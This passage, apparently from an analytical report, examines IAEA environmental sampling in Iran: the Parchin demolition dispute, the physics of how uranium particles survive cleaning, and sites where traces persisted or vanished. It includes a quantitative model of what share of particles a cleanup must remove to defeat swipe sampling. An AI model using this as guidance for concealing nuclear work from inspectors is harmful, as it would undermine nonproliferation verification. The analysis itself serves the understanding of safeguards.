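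Kelley's point about the distant field is stronger, especially if the chamber existed. A sealed vessel is meant to keep the products of an explosion inside, and the IAEA itself had said that a chamber could prevent nuclear material from contaminating the site. If the chamber worked, scraping earth hundreds of metres away would have removed no relevant traces.

Some uranium could still have got out, because people have to open, ventilate and clean a chamber after each test. *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018) describes an Iranian safety document about a test on 15 February 2003, from an archive that Israel seized in Tehran. The document's author reported no radiation outside the chamber after the explosion, but the waste inside held more uranium than the normal background, and gases escaped into the hall when staff opened the door. If the document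 is genuine, there was a reason to wash the building, and perhaps to dig up the ground next to it where the water ran, but the document gives no reason to level a field 500 metres away. The figure of 25 hectares, the most striking number in the dispute, is therefore weak evidence of a clean-up, and the deeper digging near the building is much stronger evidence.

Kelley also argued that soil was of little use to inspectors, because its natural uranium makes tiny man-made particles harder to find. He was right that the inside of the building was the better place to look, but he overstated the case against soil. In 2008, soil from the site of a bombed reactor in Syria yielded a significant number of processed uranium particles.

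The two sides even disagreed about how many buildings had been demolished. The IAEA counted five "buildings or structures", the Institute two, and Kelley one, a small outbuilding he thought had been a garage. He said another building that others had reported destroyed was still there in the latest images. The Institute's analysis of the January 2013 image explains part of the difference, since it found that Iran had by then rebuilt the smaller of the two demolished buildings. The IAEA did not identify its five in these reports. Some may have been minor structures that the other analysts did not count or could not see in their images.

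Analysts also disagreed about the covers over the buildings. In August 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site* interpreted them as tarpaulins that could contain dust during cleaning or hide a demolition. Kelley thought they were sheets of pink styrofoam insulation like those used on American building sites, and noted that raw materials lay nearby and that crews later put new roofs on both buildings. The Institute still described the covering on the northern building as a tarp in 2018. Kelley's reading fits the later roof work well. But insulating and recladding a building also replaces the surfaces an inspector would want to wipe for samples, so identifying the pink material does little to show how the work affected the evidence.

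A concrete wall backed by piled earth at the south end of the main building was even harder to interpret. The IAEA had taken it as a sign that people had probably used high explosives inside. Kelley (2015), in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, compared it with the dozens of blast barriers elsewhere at Parchin. Blast barriers normally slope on both sides, stand some distance from the building, have no concrete face and protect every side where people are at risk. This wall had none of these features. Kelley concluded that it was more likely a shield against the beam of an industrial X-ray machine used to check welds.

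This careful comparison shows that the IAEA's inference from the wall was weaker than its wording suggested. However, the agency had also received information that Iran used X-ray equipment to watch the compression in weapon-related experiments. Even if Kelley is right that the wall was an X-ray shield, an analyst would still need to know what people were X-raying, which satellite images of a building's exterior cannot show.

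### Iran's explanations

Iran gave several accounts of the work over three years. In a letter of 29 August 2012, it called the allegation of nuclear activities "baseless" and said that the recent work had nothing to do with the location the IAEA had specified. The IAEA replied in its next report that the letter and the images together made access more necessary. Iran's denial is hard to reconcile with the images, which show the liquid, the covers and the new walls at the building the IAEA had named.

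Two days after the letter, Foreign Minister Ali Akbar Salehi argued instead that the accusation had no technical meaning because nobody can clean up the evidence of a nuclear-linked test, according to Iran Watch's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Ali Akbar Salehi Comments* (2012). If he was right, a clean-up would have been futile. Officials might still have ordered one because they did not share his confidence or because removing some particles seemed better than leaving them all.

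In August 2015 the foreign ministry attributed the latest construction to road repairs. Kelley had also noticed a new road and thought the garage had been removed to make room for it. Road work could explain the scraped ground, the missing outbuilding, the heavy vehicles and the asphalt, but not why crews replaced the walls and roof of the one building that inspectors had asked to enter.

It remains unclear why Iran would destroy evidence in full view. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Time for Action on Iran at IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* acknowledged that Iran was well aware the world was watching. Kelley's *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin* proposes that Iran was testing the IAEA's intelligence, changing the site and demanding proof of the chamber to learn what the agency could see and whether it had any real evidence.

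Albright and Avagyan had already dismissed a similar theory, that the work was a clever negotiating tactic. They argued that Iran had shown little interest in successful negotiations and that its actions had raised suspicion around the world. Kelley's theory is possible, but nothing in the images supports it over the alternatives, and it would mean Iran spent years making itself look guilty for a modest gain. Cleaning up in the open makes sense if a government expects suspicion to harm it less than a positive sample would, and Iran had some reason to expect that after Lavisan-Shian.

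### What the visit settled

On 20 September 2015 Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, entered the main building with his head of safeguards. They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment, a ventilation system that looked incomplete, and a floor with what the IAEA called "an unusual cross-section". Iranian staff had taken the environmental samples, under an arrangement that itself became disputed.

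The visit showed that the chamber was not in the building that day. It also showed that the work had reached the interior, which satellites could not have established. This countered Kelley's suggestion that the IAEA was worrying about minor landscaping. The agency concluded that Iran's work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

Iran told the IAEA that the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. The agency said that its images and the samples did not support this, although a refurbishment could have removed traces of those chemicals as well as any other traces. Iran also produced an aerial photograph to contest the agency's satellite images. The IAEA then obtained new images from other sources, and these supported earlier indications that a large cylindrical object had been at the location in the summer of 2000.

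The visit did not show whether an explosive chamber had ever been inside. Kelley thought it had not. He argued that such a vessel would have been about the size of a reactor pressure vessel, which few companies can make, and that nobody could have designed it in 1999 and 2000 and installed it in 2000. He also argued that it would have been poorly suited to developing a first nuclear weapon, because it was too large for the smallest experiments and too small for a full-scale one, and tests in the open or in a tunnel were cheaper. The Institute replied that the Soviet, American and British programmes had all used chambers, and that a chamber would hide the tests from aircraft and satellites.

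Kelley's most specific argument was about removal. He estimated that the steel weighed about 200 tonnes and the concrete block about 700. Workers would have had to break up the reinforced concrete, cut the steel into perhaps 200 sections and cart everything away. The job would have needed dozens of workers and trucks, and he knew of no images showing them.

Removing 900 tonnes would have taken only 45 loads if each lorry carried 20 tonnes, and the IAEA had reported the frequent presence of trucks, equipment and personnel in 2012. Crews had also opened up part of the roof and the outer walls. Breaking up the block inside a standing building would still have been slow and difficult, and Kelley was right that nobody had published an image of it. The odd floor might be a trace of the missing foundation, but the IAEA did not say so.

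If a chamber existed, workers could also have removed it between late 2003 and February 2005. According to the IAEA's information, the building was in use until the first date, and the agency's images show virtually no activity from the second. Iran was reportedly cleaning or disposing of AMAD workplaces during that period. Nobody was watching the building, because the IAEA did not identify it until 2011. If the chamber was removed then, the absence of trucks in later images would not be evidence that it never existed.

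Photographs from the seized archive later strengthened the case that it had. Some show a large cylinder inside a building, with a concrete block around it. Albright, Burkhard and their co-authors, who included a former head of IAEA safeguards, compared these with outdoor photographs and satellite images. They matched the vents, windows, doors, drive and concrete wall, and noted that the cylinder sits slightly east of the building's centre line, as it does in a satellite image taken during construction in 2000.

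The photographs came from Israel, which had a strong interest in the outcome, but a forger would have had to get many small details right. They greatly weaken Kelley's claim that Iran could not have built such a vessel. They show much less about why Iran changed the site after 2012, since a government might strip a building because of what it once held or because it no longer needed it.

The IAEA also did not examine the northernmost building during the visit, because the 2015 arrangement gave it access to the main building only. According to the 2018 analysis, the archive shows that the northernmost building had housed a smaller explosive chamber and an X-ray system for filming explosive tests. Iran had covered and extensively modified that building, too, after 2012.

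## Why uranium particles survive cleaning, and when they do not

The amount of dust the original work released matters as much as the effort put into cleaning. Nobody outside Iran knew how much uranium, if any, the main building at Parchin had ever held. If workers had processed kilograms of uranium powder there, new walls and a new roof would probably not have hidden it. If they had set off a few explosions inside a sealed steel vessel, the clean-up crews might have had very little to remove.

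Rauf writes in *Environmental Sampling in Iran* that a state cannot confidently erase all signs of nuclear material from a place where people have used it, a strong version of what inspectors usually assume. He is probably right about work with uranium powder or gas. The claim is weaker for small jobs, and some weapons work involves no uranium at all.

### From a gram to billions of particles

Uranium dioxide, the compound in most reactor fuel, weighs about 11 grams per cubic centimetre. The weight of a round particle follows from its size:

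weight = density × π × diameter³ ÷ 6

For a sphere one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, this comes to about 6 picograms, or 6 trillionths of a gram. One gram of uranium dioxide could yield about 170 billion such particles. *Determination of picogram amounts of uranium in micrometre-sized particles by isotope dilution* (2021) reports measurements consistent with the estimate, finding picogram amounts of uranium in particles that chemists made as a reference material for safeguards laboratories.

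No workshop turns a whole gram into fine dust, but if a millionth of that gram escaped as one-micrometre particles, there would be about 170,000 of them. A particle ten times wider weighs a thousand times more, so the same loss in ten-micrometre particles would produce only about 170. Because the count depends so heavily on particle size, any estimate is rough, even when inspectors know how much uranium a workshop handled.

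A one-micrometre particle contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, put the minimum needed to detect uranium at about 5 million atoms and to do a full isotopic analysis at about 5 billion. Once analysts had found a single particle of this size, the best instruments of the 1990s could therefore have identified enriched uranium in it.

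Finding a uranium particle is the harder part, since a swipe picks up millions of dust particles, according to Wagman. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* describes how an instrument at the European Union's laboratory in Karlsruhe scans the dust, locates the uranium particles and estimates their enrichment, then measures all the uranium isotopes in single particles. The whole process takes no more than 24 hours.

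A cleaning crew would have great difficulty checking its own work. Based on the half-lives of its isotopes, a one-micrometre particle of natural uranium dioxide emits an alpha particle about once every three months, far too rarely for a hand-held radiation counter to detect. A room can look spotless and give no reading on the counter while thousands of particles remain.

### How the dust travels

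Moving almost any solid material creates tiny particles, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that some pass through even the finest ventilation filters. Pressurized liquids and gases seep past pumps and valve seals. According to the Joint Research Centre, environmental sampling relies on the principle that every process emits some material, however tight its seals.

People, equipment and air currents then carry the particles further, so inspectors do not have to wipe the exact spot where the work took place, because common areas and adjacent rooms usually collect enough dust. The IAEA tested this in the 1990s at Pelindaba, a South African site where an enrichment plant had made uranium for nuclear weapons before it closed. Swipes from the process area, auxiliary rooms and outside the buildings gave comparable results. Rebuilding only the workshop may therefore leave plenty of evidence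 in nearby rooms.

Settled dust also rises again when people walk on it or air moves over it. Specialists call this resuspension, and it can be a serious hazard. After an accident or a dirty bomb, it is the main way in which emergency workers come to inhale radioactive material, according to a study for Germany's radiation protection office, BfS (2012). Researchers measure it with a ratio:

resuspension factor = particles per cubic metre of air ÷ particles per square metre of surface

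Suppose 10 million particles lie evenly over a floor of 100 square metres, and the resuspension factor is one millionth per metre. Each square metre of floor holds 100,000 particles, so each cubic metre of air holds a tenth of a particle on average. If the room is three metres high, about 30 particles are in the air at any moment. That is a tiny share of the total, but over months of work, particles can keep settling in ducts, on ceilings and in neighbouring rooms. These numbers are only an illustration. *Radionuclide resuspension across ecosystems and environmental disturbances* notes that measured factors depend on the site.

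Dust that has lain undisturbed for a long time is less easily stirred back into the air. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories found that earlier models overestimated this resuspension both just after a release and much later. Some of the models assumed that the resuspension factor, the ratio of contamination in the air to contamination on the ground, never falls below one billionth per metre, which was too high for the late measurements. The models deal with contaminated ground, so dust indoors may behave differently. Still, the finding is mildly encouraging for inspectors who arrive years late, provided nobody has removed the surface.

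### Why small particles are hard to remove

A particle resting on a wall clings to it through van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules. Johnson, Kendall and Roberts worked out how hard one must pull to detach a small sphere from a smooth surface:

force = 1.5 × π × W × radius

Here W is the energy needed to separate one square metre of the two materials. The force shrinks in proportion to the radius, while the particle's weight shrinks with the cube of the radius, so smaller particles are held more strongly relative to their weight. Assuming W is 0.05 joules per square metre, the force holding a one-micrometre sphere of uranium dioxide is about two million times its weight. On a rough surface, a particle on a bump touches less of the surface and comes off more easily, whereas one in a pit may touch it at several points and lie out of a cloth's reach.

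Calderin Morales (2010), in *Modeling of Loose Contamination Scenarios to Predict the Amount of Contamination Removed*, tested how much loose contamination came off different materials. For particles between 37 and 149 micrometres, only the interaction between particle and surface made a significant difference. For particles of 5 micrometres, the interaction between particle and wipe also mattered. An inspector cannot apply a single removal rate to a whole building, because the same cleaning effort may leave very different amounts on concrete and on plastic.

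Inspectors' swipes have to overcome the same forces to pull particles off a wall. In *Method to Determine Collection Efficiency of Particles by Swipe Sampling*, Verkouteren, Staymates and colleagues (2008) spread plastic spheres on test surfaces, wiped the surfaces in a controlled way and counted the spheres before and after. The wipes collected 42-micrometre spheres more efficiently than 9-micrometre ones, and pressing harder did not help much. Many spheres came loose without sticking to the wipe, so the researchers concluded that a better swipe would need to hold particles better.

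Gillen, Lawrence and colleagues later scored the surface of commercial wipes to give them more texture. The modified wipes collected 3 to 13 times as many particles as the ordinary ones. Where the gain was thirteenfold, the ordinary wipe must have missed more than nine-tenths of the particles.

Both experiments used materials for explosives screening, so cotton cloths and uranium dust may behave differently. The particles had also been on the surfaces for only a short time, unlike dust that has sat for years under paint or grease. Oak Ridge and Savannah River, two US national laboratories, have done work closer to the inspectors' needs. *Comparison of active and passive environmental sampling for safeguards applications* covers tests of 40 natural and synthetic cloths that contain little uranium, which matters because uranium in the fibres would contaminate the sample.

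### Which work leaves traces

Uranium conversion spreads a lot of material. The uranium passes through several chemical forms, as powder, solution and sometimes gas, and some can escape at every transfer. A pilot plant can handle kilograms or more over several years, so dust builds up in many places.

Enrichment plants handle less powder, but they work with uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when heated. When it leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air:

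UF₆ + 2 H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4 HF

The first product, uranyl fluoride, settles as fine solid particles. It has almost no natural background in the atmosphere, according to *Ultrafast Laser Filament-induced Fluorescence Spectroscopy of Uranyl Fluoride*, so it is evidence of processing even when its isotope ratio is natural. Leaks can occur anywhere in the plant, from the stages with depleted uranium to those with the most enriched. The particles can therefore show the highest enrichment the operators reached, even if they later returned to making low-enriched fuel.

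Uranium dust can remain in a building for years. The Office of Technology Assessment describes swipes from a building at Lucas Heights in Australia that had once housed a small centrifuge development programme. Workers had dismantled the equipment 14 years earlier, but the swipes still contained both low-enriched and depleted uranium. Some of the uranium was more depleted than Australia had declared, with only 0.3 per cent uranium-235. An investigation traced it to early tests, missing from the declaration, in which operators had fed the centrifuges with uranium that was already depleted. Nobody at Lucas Heights had set out to hide anything, so the case is weaker evidence of how well dust survives a determined clean-up.

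Machining uranium metal, such as the drilling that the IAEA suspects at Lavisan-Shian, probably leaves far fewer particles. Much of the metal comes off as large, heavy chips and flakes, so each gram yields few pieces. Drilling also creates some fine dust, and uranium metal oxidises, but drilling one small disc might take only a few hours in a single room.

After an explosive test in a sealed chamber, workers can remove most of the evidence by taking the chamber away. Any particles that escaped when people opened it could be enough to detect, but inspectors who take wipe samples in the empty building cannot know how well the seals worked.

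If the designers used a substitute metal in such tests, there are no uranium particles to find. Inspectors could look for the substitute, but finding a heavy metal with ordinary industrial uses would prove little in an explosives factory. Computer modelling of a warhead produces calculations and files, so dust from the room where it took place would look the same in a laboratory as dust from any other office.

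Equipment that has never handled nuclear material leaves no nuclear dust. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that environmental monitoring would miss a finished but unused reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. It also thought that a small enrichment plant with good filters could be quite difficult to detect from its emissions. But filters mainly protect the surroundings, and inspectors who got inside the building could still wipe its surfaces for samples.

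As a result, sampling is much better at detecting the production of nuclear material than the design of a weapon. Several of the activities that the IAEA attributed to the AMAD Plan were design work. Swipes taken where that work was done would be expected to show no nuclear material even if crews had never touched the walls.

### A simple model of detection

Inspectors can combine these factors in a short calculation:

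expected particles found = particles present × fraction left after cleaning × fraction collected and detected

chance of finding at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number)

The second formula treats each remaining particle as a separate small chance of detection. If 1,000 particles remain and inspectors have a one in 1,000 chance of finding each, the chance of missing them all is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. That is almost exactly e^(−1), where 1 is the expected number of finds. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 63 per cent.

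Suppose a workshop contained 10 million particles before the clean-up, and inspectors collect and identify one in 1,000 of those that remain. The one-in-1,000 figure is low because inspectors wipe only part of the building, the cloths leave particles behind and the laboratory may not find every particle on the cloth. Both numbers are illustrative. Ten million one-micrometre particles of uranium dioxide weigh only about 0.06 milligrams, so even a modest workshop could release that many.

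| Share removed | Particles left | Expected finds | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 99.999% | 100 | 0.1 | About 10% | Close to zero |

Removing 99.9 per cent of the particles would almost certainly fail to hide the uranium, and removing 99.99 per cent would still fail more often than not. The inspectors' chance of detecting it drops to one in ten only at around 99.999 per cent. A crew could hardly tell these levels of cleanliness apart, so a state might remove enough to escape detection but would have trouble knowing that it had. The model therefore supports Rauf's use of the word "confidently".

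The last column is less reassuring for inspectors. Since one or two stray particles are easy to explain away, inspectors might want at least five before concluding that people had worked with uranium in a building. After a clean-up that removed 99.99 per cent of the particles, they would almost always find fewer than that. The threshold of five is arbitrary, but any threshold above one makes a partial clean-up more effective. Inspectors can also find one or two particles and be unable to conclude much from them, as happened at Parchin.

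The number of particles released affects how many inspectors find as much as the cleaning does. If a small job released only 10,000 particles and nobody cleaned up, inspectors would expect to find 10, the same number as in the large workshop after a crew had removed 99.9 per cent. An ordinary clean-up that removed 99 per cent would reduce the chance of finding any particles from the small job to about one in ten.

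Inspectors can improve their chances by taking more swipes or using better cloths. If they would collect one particle on average, collecting three times as many would raise the chance of finding at least one from 63 to 95 per cent. Laboratory time limits how many swipes can be analysed. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026) describes both standard methods of particle analysis as expensive and time-consuming. The Joint Research Centre can analyse about 100 samples a year, while the IAEA collected more than 470 environmental samples worldwide in 2021, according to Wagman.

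### Where the model fails

The model assumes that particles are scattered independently, but *Detecting radioactive particles in complex environmental samples using real-time autoradiography* describes their distribution in the environment as uneven. Spills, drains and cracks can concentrate them in a few places, which can greatly reduce the chance of detection. Suppose inspectors wipe 1 per cent of the surfaces and find a tenth of the particles there, which again makes one in 1,000 overall. If 1,000 remaining particles were scattered evenly, the chance of finding at least one would be 63 per cent. If they lay in ten small patches of 100, inspectors wiping at random would have to hit one of the patches, and the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

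In practice inspectors choose deliberately where to sample. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that they learn where dust tends to collect, and clumping helps them if they choose well. It works against them if the state decides which rooms they may enter or if a new wall covers the old one. An inspector who wipes only new plasterboard may collect almost nothing, even if the building behind it is heavily contaminated. The model uses a single figure for collection, so it does not capture this difference.

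Cleaning probably also lowers the collection rate, although the formula treats cleaning and collection as separate. Cleaning removes the loose particles first, and these are the ones a swipe picks up most easily. The particles that remain are more likely to be in cracks or under paint. If the collection rate does fall, the chances in the table are too high for a second round of ordinary wiping. Inspectors can partly make up for this by sampling cracks, drains and the undersides of fittings, where particles are more likely to remain.

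In the model, any particle also counts as a find, including one that came from elsewhere. If outside contamination added an average of 0.1 particles to each set of samples, a building that had never held uranium would still yield at least one particle about one time in ten. *Toxicity, Cellular Uptake, and Intracellular Fate of Particulate and Dissolved Uranium* lists reactor accidents, mining, fuel fabrication, nuclear tests and depleted-uranium munitions as possible sources. Natural uranium in building materials is another. Inspectors in Iraq found a building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the level in ore that miners would consider worth extracting.

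Inspectors can themselves bring particles to a site. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a scientist from an American laboratory apparently left particles from his own workplace at several sites during the early inspections in Iraq. His colleagues unknowingly collected them and got false readings. Rauf called such contamination rare but not unknown, and thought it gave Iran a reasonable ground for wanting its own technicians to take the samples at Parchin while IAEA inspectors watched.

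Analysts can sometimes narrow down the source from the positions of particles on a swipe. Bradley, Burleson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping of uranium particles on J-type swipes with microextraction-ICP-MS*, divided the centre of a small cellulose swipe into 34 spots and measured the uranium isotopes at each one. A group of identical particles in one spot could be a single fragment that broke up on the cloth, and would then count as one find instead of several.

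## Cleaned sites that still held uranium, and the cost of delay

Inspectors found processed uranium at four sites in Iran that crews had already rebuilt, demolished or scraped. These cases are the nearest thing to a field test of whether particles survive a real clean-up. They also bear on how long a state can delay inspectors before the evidence is gone, a question that divided American experts in 2015.

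### Kalaye Electric: five months of refusals

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that the Kalaye Electric Company had made centrifuge parts at a workshop in Tehran. It denied that anyone had used nuclear material there and said all testing had relied on simulation. The IAEA (2003) accepted that a workshop making only parts is not a nuclear facility that Iran had to declare. Iran had also not yet signed the Additional Protocol, so the agency had to appeal to Iran's stated policy of transparency when it asked to visit and take samples.

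Inspectors went to the workshop in March. Officials kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and they had no keys. In June the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, repeated on state television that Iran would allow no samples. He called the workshop a non-nuclear location and said that agreeing would lead to many similar requests, according to The Electricity Forum's *Iran reiterates no sampling at alleged nuke plant*. Iran refused again in July, when officials said they needed time to propose a comprehensive solution to all enrichment questions. Inspectors finally took samples between 9 and 12 August.

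The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reported that by then crews had removed walls and repainted large areas of the workshop. Iran told the inspectors that it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis (examining objects without damaging them). On 26 August, before it had any results, the IAEA warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of the sampling.

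The laboratories still found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium in the samples that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock, and the agency told Iran this on 16 September. Five weeks later Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of gas imported in 1991, whose disappearance Iran had previously blamed on leaking valves.

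That quantity helps explain why the renovation failed. If all 1.9 kilograms had reacted with damp air, it would have formed about 1.7 kilograms of uranyl fluoride. If only a millionth of that had escaped as particles one micrometre across, there would have been about 500 million of them, fifty times as many as in the detection model's illustrative workshop.

The pattern of contamination also survived. In February 2004 the IAEA reported that particles enriched to 36 per cent uranium-235 had come almost entirely from one room. Iran attributed them to imported centrifuge parts, but inspectors had found only negligible traces of 36 per cent uranium on those parts, and the level of contamination in the room suggested that more than trace quantities had been there. The agency later accepted that most of Iran's highly enriched particles had probably come from abroad. But in 2004 the pattern let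 inspectors ask a precise question about a particular room, eleven months after officials had said that no keys were available for one of the buildings.

The agency had other evidence against Iran's account besides the swipes. In June 2003 its centrifuge specialists had concluded that Iran could not have developed machines as advanced as those at Natanz, its main enrichment site, without testing them with uranium gas. Iran was able to dispute this as a matter of opinion, and it changed its account only after seeing the laboratory results.

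Early in October, Iran told inspectors that it had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. According to the IAEA, the machines were in fact in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and Iran showed them to inspectors at Natanz at the end of the month.

### Varamin: an orderly closure

Nobody was asking to inspect Varamin when Iran closed it. The IAEA assessed that the plant operated between 1999 and 2003. Staff milled and processed uranium ore, converted it into uranium oxide and, on a laboratory scale, made the fluorides needed for enrichment.

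Albright and colleagues, summarising the agency's report of May 2025, describe a methodical closure in late 2003 and 2004. Staff measured how contaminated each piece of equipment was and packed the equipment into 13 shipping containers by level of contamination. They considered five of the containers essential. Crews then demolished most of the buildings.

The staff at Varamin had instruments, time and privacy, yet the samples that inspectors took in August 2020 still contained anthropogenic uranium consistent with conversion work. The case is strong evidence that particles last a long time, but weaker evidence that they would survive a crew trying to defeat swipes. The staff seem to have measured contamination to decide what to keep and how to pack it. Instruments for that job are far too crude to find the last few thousand particles on a building site, and the staff may not have cared about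 those.

In June 2023 Iran said that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where the particles came from, and that no nuclear activity or storage had taken place there. In March 2024 it added that it had never had an undeclared location that it was required to declare. Iran did not explain in either statement how the particles reached the site.

Iran has suggested sabotage more generally, which could in principle explain the Varamin particles. A saboteur who knew what the IAEA suspected could have chosen uranium whose chemistry matched those suspicions. But the saboteur would have had to reach the site before the inspectors did, and sabotage would also have to explain quite different particles at other sites. In February 2025 the IAEA still regarded the Varamin particles as unexplained.

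### Turquzabad: the dust stayed and the containers left

Albright and colleagues report that, in the IAEA's view, Iran kept nuclear material or equipment from its earlier project at Turquzabad, an open-air storage yard in Tehran, from 2009 to 2018. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, named the site publicly in September 2018, after Iran had already removed more than a dozen containers, according to Ynet's *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran*. From early November, commercial satellite images showed crews scraping and landscaping the ground. Inspectors took samples in February 2019.

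The IAEA was probably responsible for some of that delay. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the agency could have asked for a visit at 24 hours' notice. Amano, then its Director General, had said in October 2018 that the agency did not take outside information at face value. He had a good reason, since an agency that sent inspectors wherever a hostile government suggested would soon lose the cooperation of the states it inspects. But the scraping started while the IAEA was still checking Israel's information.

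The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, low-enriched uranium with detectable uranium-236, and slightly depleted uranium. The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It also thought that containers from Varamin had ended up in the yard. But Varamin could not account for the enriched and depleted particles, so at least some of the contamination must have had another source.

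The inspectors could not recover the containers. The IAEA believes that workers dismantled some of them in the yard and took others away intact in 2018, to a place it does not know. Iran said in August 2023 that workers had dismantled every container on site, and promised information on where the pieces had gone. By February 2025, Iran had not supplied that information.

The scraping therefore failed to hide that uranium had been there, but this did not help the IAEA find the uranium. Moving the containers had already done more to conceal it than scraping could. Even a visit the day after Netanyahu's speech would have been too late to find the containers that were gone by then.

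### Marivan: the bunker nobody entered

Marivan had an outdoor explosives range and a separate support area. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA believes Iran carried out explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, in which a shell of explosive drives a shock wave inwards. It also believes Iran was preparing a "cold test", which uses a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. The agency has no information on whether that test took place, so perhaps very little uranium was ever at the site.

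The IAEA questioned Iran about the undeclared locations in 2019. According to Albright and colleagues, crews hastily razed the support area that year, after a first request for access. The agency formally requested visits to Marivan and Varamin in January 2020. Iran refused for seven months, and inspectors reached Marivan in September, or in August according to Albright and colleagues. They could not enter a control bunker at the range, and Iran later demolished the bunker.

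Samples from the rest of the site contained human-processed uranium, including depleted uranium. In 2023 Iran gave the IAEA an explanation for the depleted particles, which the agency called possible. According to press reports at the time, Iran attributed them to contamination from a mine and laboratory that a Soviet organisation had once run in the area. The agency then stopped pursuing the matter.

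Marivan is the least conclusive of the four finds. The particles survived but had more than one possible explanation, and the bunker that might have helped show which was right no longer exists.

### What six sites can prove

The obvious comparison is with Lavisan-Shian, where inspectors found nothing, and Parchin, where they found two particles. The table lists all six sites in order of the time between clean-up and sampling. Iran admitted the uranium work at Kalaye Electric. The rest is the IAEA's assessment or suspicion.

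| Site | Time from clean-up to sampling | Work with uranium | What inspectors could sample | Uranium found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Under five months | Centrifuge tests with 1.9 kg of gas | Partly rebuilt workshop | Several enriched types |
| Turquzabad | About three months | Nine years of storage | Scraped yard | Several types |
| Lavisan-Shian | Three to seven months | Drilling of at least one metal disc | Bare ground | None |
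| Marivan | About a year | Planned, perhaps never done | Range and part of the support area | Some, including depleted |
| Parchin | Up to three and a half years | Possible tests in a sealed chamber | Refurbished main building | Two particles |
| Varamin | About 16 years | Pilot plant for about four years | Ground and remaining buildings | Processed uranium |

The results fit the amount of uranium at a site. The sites where people handled it by the kilogram, or for years, all gave clear results. The length of the wait does not predict the result, since inspectors succeeded after 16 years at Varamin and failed after a few months at Lavisan-Shian.

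But the sites differ in other ways too. At Lavisan-Shian, crews removed the rubble as well as the buildings, and at Parchin, new walls and a new roof replaced many of the surfaces that inspectors would have wiped. Inspectors sampled Lavisan-Shian in 2004 and Varamin in 2020, and laboratory instruments improved in between. These two sites are the closest to a matched pair, since the same organisation ran both and crews demolished both within about a year. Their opposite results could come from the scale of the work, the removal of the rubble or the better instruments, and two cases are too few to tell these causes apart.

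The successes also don't give a reliable detection rate. Kalaye, Varamin and Turquzabad can be treated as three cleaned sites where people had handled a lot of uranium, and inspectors found it at all three. If inspectors detected uranium at only 37 per cent of such sites, they would still find it at three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). The three results are therefore compatible with inspectors missing more than half of such sites.

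That calculation also treats the three sites as a fair sample, although the IAEA chose them because of information it already had. All three belonged to one country, and perhaps some of the same people cleaned more than one of them, so another state might clean its sites better or worse.

A handful of cases is more useful for testing claims that something always happens. One find of uranium at a demolished plant is enough to refute the claim that demolition always removes it. The claim that uranium always leaves a trace inspectors can find is harder to refute. Lavisan-Shian is an example of a successful clean-up if someone handled uranium there, but the evidence for that is the IAEA's own assessment, and anyone who rejects it can say the samples were clean because there was nothing to find.

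### The 24-day limit

The July 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set a deadline for access to undeclared locations in Iran. Its first annex describes the procedure.

The IAEA tells Iran why a place concerns it and asks for an explanation. If the answer does not satisfy the agency, it may request access in writing and give its reasons. Iran may propose some other way of settling the question. The two sides have 14 days from the request to agree. If they fail, the matter goes to the Joint Commission, which consisted of Iran, the six powers that negotiated the deal and the European Union. The Commission has seven days to advise what Iran must do, and five of its eight votes are enough. Iran then has three days to comply:

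14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five votes in total, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even if they all voted against it. If Iran still refused, another party could start a process to restore United Nations sanctions, which would take roughly two more months.

Supporters saw the deadline as an improvement on the Additional Protocol, which remained in use alongside it. The protocol provides for access within 24 hours but sets no final deadline if a state disputes the request. At Parchin, where the protocol was not in operation, the dispute over access had lasted three and a half years. Critics instead compared the deal with the inspections at any time and place that some American officials had spoken of during the negotiations.

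Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist who had helped to negotiate the deal, argued that a state could not remove every trace of uranium in 24 days. He reasoned that uranium stays radioactive for billions of years and that laboratories can identify microscopic amounts. President Obama added that no one can hide a nuclear facility in a closet, and that the United States would watch any suspicious site during those 24 days.

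David Albright and Olli Heinonen, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards department, were among those who disagreed. They largely accepted that a big enrichment plant would be detected, but they worried about smaller work, such as running a modest number of centrifuges, and about activities that need no uranium, such as making centrifuge parts or testing high explosives. Albright thought that Iran could clear out a small operation in 24 days and that inspectors should not count on it to make mistakes. Heinonen argued that a timetable open to dispute would reduce the chance of detection at undeclared sites, where safeguards were already weakest.

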